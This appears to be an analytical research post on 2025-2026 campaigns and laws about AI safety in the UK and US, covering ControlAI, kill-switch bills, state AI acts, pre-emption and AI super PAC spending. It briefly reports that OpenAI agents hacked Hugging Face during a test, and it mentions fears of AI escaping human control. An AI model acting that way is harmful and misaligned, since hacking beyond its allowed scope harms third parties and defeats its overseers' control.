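This was an emergency brake rather than a ban, since a company could have kept building superintelligence until something went wrong. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* also overstates what the clause did, saying that it defines superintelligence and could be the first law to do so. The clause's list of definitions includes terms such as "data centre" and "AI system", but not superintelligence. The phrase ControlAI quotes comes from a list of subjects that ministers would have to cover in reports every six months. It describes AI that can escape human oversight and undermine security, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'".

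The House of Commons debated the clause on 16 June. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Sobel argued for it, then said he would not push it to a vote and asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill. Two other MPs on the government side spoke in favour of such powers. MPs rejected all three amendments they voted on that day, the closest by 162 to 246, then passed the bill at its third reading, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

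NC12 would very probably have lost too, but a vote, unlike a list of signatures, would have shown how many MPs were willing to oppose the government over AI safety.

Howse (2026) reported in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* that parliamentarians complained in July of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes how Lord Clement-Jones, another supporter of ControlAI, then revived the amendment's idea by proposing a similar shutdown power in the Lords. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

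### A British bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to displace, evade or disable the human authorities responsible. This is close to the second part of the Sanders–Casar definition. The British definition would not cover an AI system that outperformed people at every task but could not threaten the UK's security in this way. The bill would also restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to building superintelligence.

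Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and the government said this one was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the next stage, the second reading, for 13 November.

Burnham later adopted some of the campaign's concerns but not its main demand. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He plans to use Britain's leadership of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI. The September letter had asked him to use that position to pursue an international agreement.

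This could reflect the letter's influence, but Burnham had other reasons to act, including the Hugging Face hack. He cited the assessment of the government's AI Security Institute and disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions.

### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. As they disclose, they belong to a group that ControlAI staff founded. The table includes the six comparison campaigns that counted members of Parliament, with annual rates calculated from the post's figures.

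| Campaign and launch year | Who was counted | Number | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 2005 | MPs who signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| ControlAI, 2024 | MPs, peers and devolved members | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | MPs who backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | MPs and peers who backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
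| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | Conservative MPs who opposed net-zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | Conservative MPs, at its peak | over 130 | 15 years | 9 |
| Results UK, 1986 | Members of parliamentary groups | over 375 | 40 years | 9 |

The other two campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI's. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters.

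ControlAI's high rank depends on counting peers and devolved politicians. It had recruited about 46 MPs by May 2026, or 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs over five and a half years, which is also 35 a year, and the People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast. The post claims that ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That figure appears to come from dividing all 125 signatories by the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, although 32 of the signatories sit elsewhere. Counting only the 93 Westminster signatories gives about 6.6%.

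The claim about efficiency has similar problems. The post's statement that ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign conflicts with its own table, which lists about three parliamentary staff for ControlAI, one or two for Zero Hour, and no paid staff for the Net Zero Scrutiny Group. The table also rates the commitment ControlAI asked for as "high", the same as Zero Hour's request to back a specific bill, though asking a government to keep its promise to regulate seems less demanding.

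ControlAI had a harder start than Zero Hour in one respect. Few politicians had heard of extinction risk from superintelligence in 2024, whereas Parliament had already passed a climate law and adopted a net-zero target before Zero Hour began. ControlAI did well to recruit 93 members of the two Houses in 16 months with three parliamentary staff and no contacts.

The implications for the chances of a ban are much less clear. The comparison includes only well-known and relatively successful campaigns, so it cannot show how often campaigns recruit quickly and still fail. It also does not compare politicians whom ControlAI approached with similar ones it did not. Some of those it approached may have become worried about AI simply by following the news.

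The Big Ask is the most useful comparison because it ended in a law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and more than 100 organisations joined. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. In contrast, the government rejected ControlAI's bill 21 months after the group began its outreach. However, the Big Ask had far more staff, and climate change was already a familiar issue. The then Conservative leader, David Cameron, also supported a climate law, so the government risked looking weaker on climate than the Conservatives if it refused. We can't tell how much the letters contributed.

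### Canada

Canadian politicians have signed a stronger statement than British ones. ControlAI's Canadian *Campaign Statement* calls on Canada to negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". Its named supporters include Liberal and Conservative MPs and two senators. MP Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all MPs in the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs candidates only in Quebec.

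One ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and Miotti credits the group's work with leading to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Witnesses included Miotti, his colleague Connor Leahy, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The hearings let the campaign's allies make their case to lawmakers but did not commit those lawmakers to anything.

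In the Canadian campaign, politicians from several parties endorsed a prohibition when asked for one directly. ControlAI has not published a Canadian equivalent of the 48.5% figure, so it is unclear how many refused. Endorsing negotiations is also easier than voting for a domestic ban, and most of the companies trying to build superintelligence are in other countries.

### Campaigns in the United States

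By contrast, when the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety rules, raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research with congressional staff, the staff usually looked blank and soon ended the meeting. This account probably dates from 2024 or soon after, since it mentions the fight over California's AI safety bill SB 1047. Its author thought that Congress would not consider a moratorium by the US alone without protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. He added that a smaller movement might be enough if there was credible evidence that Britain, the EU and China would join. He stressed that this was speculation.

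By September 2026, lawmakers in both Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers this trend. The American bill came without protests on that scale or an agreement with China, so the forecast was too pessimistic about whether any member of Congress would propose a ban. It may still be right about what it would take to pass one, since the support of two left-wing sponsors is weak evidence of how a typical congressional office would react.

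More offices are at least willing to hear the case. ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff on the need for a global prohibition. Most meetings were with staff. In roughly the first nine months, the group met with 18 members and with staff from more than 90 offices, according to lgonza and the co-author. ControlAI has not said how many of those members or offices later supported a ban, so its figures do not contradict the Center for AI Policy's account. It is also unclear how much the briefings contributed to the Sanders–Casar bill, which came less than two months after the Hugging Face hack.

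American campaigns also disagree about what to ask for. Sanders has proposed a moratorium on data centres, but ControlAI does not support such moratoriums because it thinks they do nothing about extinction risk. 5 Calls, a non-profit that writes scripts for people who want to phone Congress, lists six demands in *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, and callers choose up to three. The list includes support for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, support for a separate AI Kill Switch Act, and oversight of data centres' use of land, water and energy.

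Even callers who name the Act may not be thinking of the ban. The script asks members to support the Act to "pause advanced development until federal safety regulations are in place", and it mentions prohibiting superintelligence only in the bill's title.

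## Histories of AI bills under public pressure and industry lobbying

AI companies and their allies have tried since early 2025 to get federal pre-emption, a national rule that overrides state AI laws. By December 2026 Congress had voted down one version, left another out of a defence bill and passed none. Most voters told pollsters they opposed pre-emption, but their opposition may not have been decisive. Governors, state attorneys general, child-safety groups and a few Republican senators also opposed it, and some of them might have stopped it without any help from the public. Companies did better in the states, where they mostly wanted to weaken bills rather than pass one.

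### The 2025 moratorium

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The vote was 215 to 214. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Several large technology companies backed the moratorium on state AI laws, and OpenAI had already asked the White House in March 2025 for federal rules that would override state ones. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in the New York Times. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, as did 17 Republican governors. Common Sense Media also campaigned against it, arguing that it threatened state laws that protect children online.

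There is little evidence that constituents changed senators' votes. Action Network's *Stop Congress from deregulating AI*, an appeal for letters to Congress, credits the result to Americans who "spoke up". It gives no count of calls or letters, and organisers seeking more letters have a reason to claim that earlier letters worked.

The 99–1 margin is also a poor measure of how many senators opposed the moratorium. Sen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it, voted to remove it after his compromise with Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats and independents opposed the moratorium, four Republican votes were enough to remove it. To know whether constituents mattered, we would need to know what persuaded a handful of Republicans.

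Blackburn had several reasons to oppose it besides any calls from Tennesseans. Her state has a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, she had worked for years on children's online safety, and she announced a run for governor a month later. Calls from constituents may have strengthened her view, but she would have been hard to win over even without them.

The House vote in May is a useful comparison because public opinion was probably much the same then as in July. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill but later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. The bill passed 215 to 214, so her vote alone could have defeated it. The difference by July was that more people in politics knew about the clause and were organising against it.

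### What voters think of pre-emption

Polls have consistently found more opposition than support, but they asked about different proposals. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) includes two of them. In a May 2025 poll by Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, nearly three in five likely voters opposed the moratorium. In a November 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, voters opposed adding pre-emption to the defence bill by 57% to 19%. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, and about a third had no view. Some opponents may have disliked the use of a military bill more than pre-emption itself.

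In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, half of likely voters said they would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules. 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar states from regulating AI, including 20% of Republicans.

The institute adds the last two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. But 66% chose one of the first two answers, which could allow federal rules to replace state ones eventually. The half who chose the middle answer are counted in both totals. The poll is therefore strong evidence that the public opposes a moratorium with nothing in its place, but much weaker evidence that it opposes pre-emption that comes with federal standards.

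### The defence bill and executive action

In November 2025, Republican leaders tried again to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered adding a clause to the annual defence bill because Congress passes one almost every year, so members find it hard to vote against the whole bill over one clause. State attorneys general objected again, and Congress passed the bill without the clause. Public opposition could explain this, but the bill's managers also had good reason to leave out anything that might lose votes.

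Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out the steps. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws.

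Federal pressure may still have worked in Utah, where it was most direct. In February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, an AI safety bill by Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to bring it back. The timing makes the letter a likely cause of the bill's failure, although many bills pass one committee and go no further.

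It is less clear whether pressure led Colorado to weaken its 2024 AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026 Gov. Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new law removed important testing requirements. But Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it, long before the lawsuits.

In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Gov. Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. The group's main argument is cost. Its chief economist estimates that federal pre-emption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, but around 94% of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use.

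### How one pre-emption clause shrank

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have tried to combine pre-emption of state laws with federal standards. Their FRONTIER Act would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report incidents and undergo outside audits. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traced the bill to a broader draft the two published in June. The part on state laws has changed twice.

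| Version | State laws it would override |
|---|---|
| Draft, June 2026 | State AI laws, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July 2026 | New duties on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Trahan's outline, 19 November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one |

The first change followed a letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, who warned that technology companies would use the three-year freeze to challenge state laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group had also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. These objections came from officials and organised groups, and the sponsors may have had their own reasons for wanting a narrower bill.

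The second change came 16 days after Democrats won control of Congress, which meant Trahan would no longer need Republican leaders to bring the bill to the House floor in 2027. Rep. Ted Lieu of California, newly elected to the Democratic leadership, had said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the new version by the end of November and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The election is the best explanation for the timing, so voters probably influenced this clause by changing which party controls the House, not by calling their representatives about pre-emption.

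### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

Anthropic's effect on the bill's text is unusually easy to trace. In July 2024 the company asked for specific changes, and in August the sponsor, state Sen. Scott Wiener, made many of them. He dropped a planned state agency for advanced AI and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Gov. Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Other critics had asked for similar changes, so Anthropic may not have been solely responsible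 for them.

Newsom could cite a poll to support either signing or vetoing SB 1047. In late August the AI Policy Institute found Californians in favour of the bill by 70% to 13%. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found them against it by 46% to 28%. The Chamber's poll told respondents that start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following orders from "state bureaucrats".

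Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. Industry lobbying and opposition within his own party may also have influenced him. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and eight California Democrats in Congress asked him to veto it. Supporters and opponents both urged the public to contact the governor. California's committee reports list the organisations on each side, but they do not count how many people did so or measure the effect.

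After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener drew on their report for a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Its sponsor in the State Assembly, Alex Bores, lost a race for Congress in 2026.

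| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Don't release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
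| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the model's computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of the model's computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

SB 1047's maximum first fine for a model that cost $100 million in computing would have been $10 million, ten times SB 53's. The deal on New York's RAISE Act also cut the maximum fine tenfold. In both states, a duty to avoid harm became mainly a duty to publish a plan and follow it. Counting only which bills passed would make SB 53 and the RAISE Act look like defeats for the companies that opposed them, although those companies avoided the strictest terms.

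Lobbying is only one possible reason for the final text of New York's law. Hochul presented the law as building on California's, and copying California's enacted compromise would have produced much the same text. Trump had also issued his executive order days before she signed, and a narrower law may have seemed safer in court. But companies had argued for the states' rules to match too, so the final text isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The companies didn't get everything they wanted, since New York kept its 72-hour deadline.

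Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, seven months after Trump's order, so the threat of lawsuits and lost broadband money did not stop every state from passing AI laws. Illinois could also provide better evidence on public contact with lawmakers than California or New York, because people and organisations there can file "witness slips" supporting or opposing a bill before a committee hearing. Researchers could use the slips to see which side mobilised more people, but not whether the slips changed any votes.

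Rep. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, was one of the eight Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. By November 2026 he was a co-sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Public opinion of AI had become more negative in between, which could explain his change of position, but researchers had also warned of extinction and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. The two bills also cover different systems, so he could have held both positions at once.

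### Congress in September 2026

The two main House bills on AI safety came before the September warnings. Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act and two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

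The bill might not have applied to the hack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the hack began in a test of an unreleased model. This suggests that Lieu and Moran had settled much of the text before they learned what happened. The hack may have influenced when they introduced the bill.

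Congressional interest in AI surged after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members had called for urgent action within three days. National polls had barely moved since spring, so a change in public opinion does not explain the timing well.

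House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the pre-election recess and vote on AI safeguards. *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported their letter on 11 September, and *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 Democrats, about half of the party's House members, backed the request. Johnson refused and sent members home on 16 September, a day early.

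Trump had already written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He had earlier favoured kill switches, but he warned that burdensome rules could make the country lose its lead. Johnson argued that companies should police themselves, and that nobody in Congress yet knew what a law should look like because the companies had the latest information (Shutt, *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability*). Johnson had other reasons to adjourn early. Members wanted to campaign, and leaving postponed a vote on impeaching the defence secretary, though he denied that this was the motive (CBS News, *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms*).

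In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track his own kill-switch bill on the day the House left. He asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did, so the bill's failure is not a measure of its support in the Senate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had pressed party leaders the day before for a vote on another AI bill. By late September, the only measure with a plausible chance before the election was about data centres' electricity costs, and *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) called it "relatively toothless".

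The reasons lawmakers gave in public are some evidence of what moved them.

| Lawmaker | Action in September 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hakeem Jeffries, House Democratic leader | Asked for the House to stay in session | Concerns raised by experts inside the AI industry |
| Hawley | Opened an inquiry into OpenAI | The Hugging Face hack |
| Blumenthal | Wrote to OpenAI for information | The Hugging Face hack |
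| Kennedy | Sought immediate passage of a kill-switch bill | AI that improves itself could escape human control |
| Paul | Blocked Kennedy's bill | It could affect search engines and medical software |
| Johnson | Rejected emergency legislation | The United States would lose the race to China |

None of these lawmakers named calls or letters from constituents as the reason. Sanders urged the Senate in December to listen to the American people, but he also cited experts who say people cannot control AI. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, quotes a policy adviser who thought most politicians were hearing directly from a researcher for the first time.

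This evidence is limited because reporters were writing about the researchers' warnings and so had reason to choose quotes about them. Politicians who are really worried about voters may also prefer to cite an expert, because it sounds more principled. The same warning did not persuade a senior Democrat on one House committee, who told Axios anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

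Cruz's response has been mixed. A year after leading the fight for the moratorium, he called the risks "scary stuff" and expressed hope for a bill by Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that would require tests for catastrophic dangers. But he also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with groups that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own, and he gave up his shares in Anthropic.

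The companies' role is also hard to classify. OpenAI and others publicly welcomed oversight but sometimes warned privately against rules they considered too strict, according to the same Journal report. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that high costs at OpenAI and Anthropic could be the real reason their leaders want to slow down. If so, a lawmaker who acts on the executives' warnings may be responding to industry pressure, even when the result is regulation. This explanation fits Coxon less well, since speaking out lost Coxon money.

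### After the election

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. They will control the agenda from January, but they cannot pass AI laws alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. Democrats would then need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

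The outgoing Congress acted first on electricity and chips. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for households against data centres' energy costs, which voters had complained about loudly. The bill would also change federal permit rules, which may matter more to companies than to households, so its broad support does not show that constituent pressure caused it.

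Leaders of both parties in the House also supported using the new defence bill to limit chip exports. The proposal advanced mainly because of a scandal over the ties of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, although Nvidia was spending record sums on lobbying. Pre-emption had failed in the previous year's defence bill with public opinion against it, and neither outcome required a surge of calls from constituents.

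Congress made less progress on AI safety itself. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Lieu wanted the kill-switch bill passed before the new Congress began, but by late November it was still in committee. Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker, has not decided whether to set up a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to protect their own authority.

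As of 4 December, lawmakers still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, told the AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier because of greater public engagement and the new state laws. Her opinion is informed, but she lobbies for such rules. State laws could also create pressure by making companies more willing to accept a federal standard. Irreplaceable, a new group that wants to halt all frontier AI development, began a campaign that week with a budget of at least $1 million.

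### Several causes, each possibly sufficient

The defeat of the moratorium is weak evidence about constituents' influence because so many others also opposed it. Suppose state officials, child-safety groups and constituents' calls each had an independent 80% chance of defeating it alone. The probability of defeat would be 99.2% (1 − 0.2³) with all three and 96% (1 − 0.2²) without the calls, so even calls that effective would have added only about 3 percentage points.

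By the same numbers, the moratorium would have failed 96% of the time if the calls had no effect and 99.2% of the time if they had a strong effect, so its failure should barely change anyone's view of whether the calls worked.

The pressures were also connected. Governors and attorneys general face voters, and child-safety groups organise many of the calls. Constituents may therefore have influenced senators through state officials, which a count of calls to the Senate would not measure.

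Polls found majorities for AI regulation throughout, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53, Hochul weakened another bill, and Utah's bill failed. Since public support stayed roughly constant, it cannot explain why some bills passed and others failed. Company support fits the results better, since Anthropic backed SB 53 and Hochul's changes removed terms that companies disliked. But Anthropic had also come close to endorsing SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it, and Connecticut's governor signed a bill that the industry opposed.

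Public opinion may matter more as a limit on what lawmakers will attempt. Proposals to pre-empt state AI laws shrank from ten years, to three years, to a clause that leaves stronger state laws in place. Most voters preferred this direction, though state officials were asking for it too. Opponents of pre-emption only had to block a change, whereas supporters of a ban on superintelligence need Congress to act.

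## The 2026 elections as evidence on AI spending and AI as a voting issue

Two rival networks of super PACs spent over $100 million on the 2026 elections, according to press counts and one network's own figures. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One network wants light federal rules on AI and the other wants stricter rules, and both claimed successes after the Democrats' landslide on 3 November. There is little evidence that either network's money decided who controls Congress. In exit polls, many voters said they cared about data centres, but this does not show whether they want superintelligence banned.

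### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to push for light federal rules that pre-empt state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same amount, according to NDTV Profit. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Its non-profit arm can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

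Public First (the political group, not the London pollster) launched a few months later to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Both networks depend heavily on money from the AI industry, so a contest between them does not simply pit the industry against its critics.

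Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action, part of the second network, had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The company did not allow its money to be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. Anthropic's restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group that can pay for its other work with the company's money can put more of its remaining donations into campaigns.

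Two smaller groups joined during 2026. Guardrails Alliance launched in June to counter Leading the Future and similar groups. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Building the Future, which is closely linked to Leading the Future, spent heavily in the last weeks of the campaign.

### What the published totals count

Estimates of the networks' spending differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they cover different things. One figure in the table comes from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

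| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million | Money Leading the Future announced as committed | NDTV Profit |
| $125 million | Donations to Leading the Future | Scripps News |
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own numbers | NDTV Profit |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
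| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries | Sledge |
| $27.38 million | Leading the Future's spending on primaries | UA.News |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future's spending on the general election | Stan |

The $50.7 million is the easiest figure to check because Sledge took it from Federal Election Commission records. If the $27.38 million covers the same committees, Public First spent the remaining $23 million or so.

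The networks' totals add up to $117 million, $38 million more than the count for House and Senate seats. State races explain a little of the gap. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race. Staff costs, issue ads and transfers to other committees could explain more.

The gap is widest for Public First, whose own total exceeds its apparent primary spending by about $40 million, even though both networks largely stayed out of general election races. Anthropic's gifts also came to about $40 million, so much of the difference could be spending on things other than elections. This is a guess, because Public First's total has no breakdown.

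Announced sums can also exceed the money a group has. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly. The rest may have been pledges or gifts to other parts of the network. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left.

Neither network was among the very largest spenders. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million.

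### The Bores primary

About 42% of the networks' primary spending went on one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, which Rep. Jerrold Nadler was vacating. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that he was far from being the front-runner in a crowded field and that the attack boosted his campaign.

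By the June vote, Leading the Future had spent about $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. Those figures total roughly $23 million, but Sledge found $21.3 million in federal records. The $15 million may be rounded up or include spending that Sledge did not count. If his total is right and $8.1 million of it was spent against Bores, Public First spent about $13.2 million. On either estimate, Public First spent at least 1.6 times as much as Leading the Future.

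Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Miller and colleagues wrote that Big Tech's money had "buried" Bores, but that description leaves out the larger sum spent supporting him. The hostile advertisements may still have cost him votes, since attacks can work even when the other side spends more. Bores also started well behind, and voters who wanted stricter AI rules could vote for Lasher instead. Some voters may also have disliked that a group with ties to an AI company spent so much on the race, even in support of regulation.

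These causes would be hard to separate even with good polling, because both networks advertised to the same voters. If some neighbourhoods had happened to see many more of the hostile advertisements than others, researchers could compare how support for Bores changed in each. The final result alone cannot show how he would have done if neither network had been involved.

Leading the Future gained little in policy from the result, since the nomination went to another candidate who wanted AI safety rules. It also lost support from donors. OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not donate again. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

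### South Carolina, California and Colorado

After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close races. By 29 October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Campaign finance experts told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. But Leading the Future may also have preferred primaries from the start, because it thought its advertisements did more to make candidates known there. That view is reasonable, since primary voters cannot use party labels to choose between candidates.

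The industry's largest spending on a close general election race was in South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". She received 46.5% of the vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

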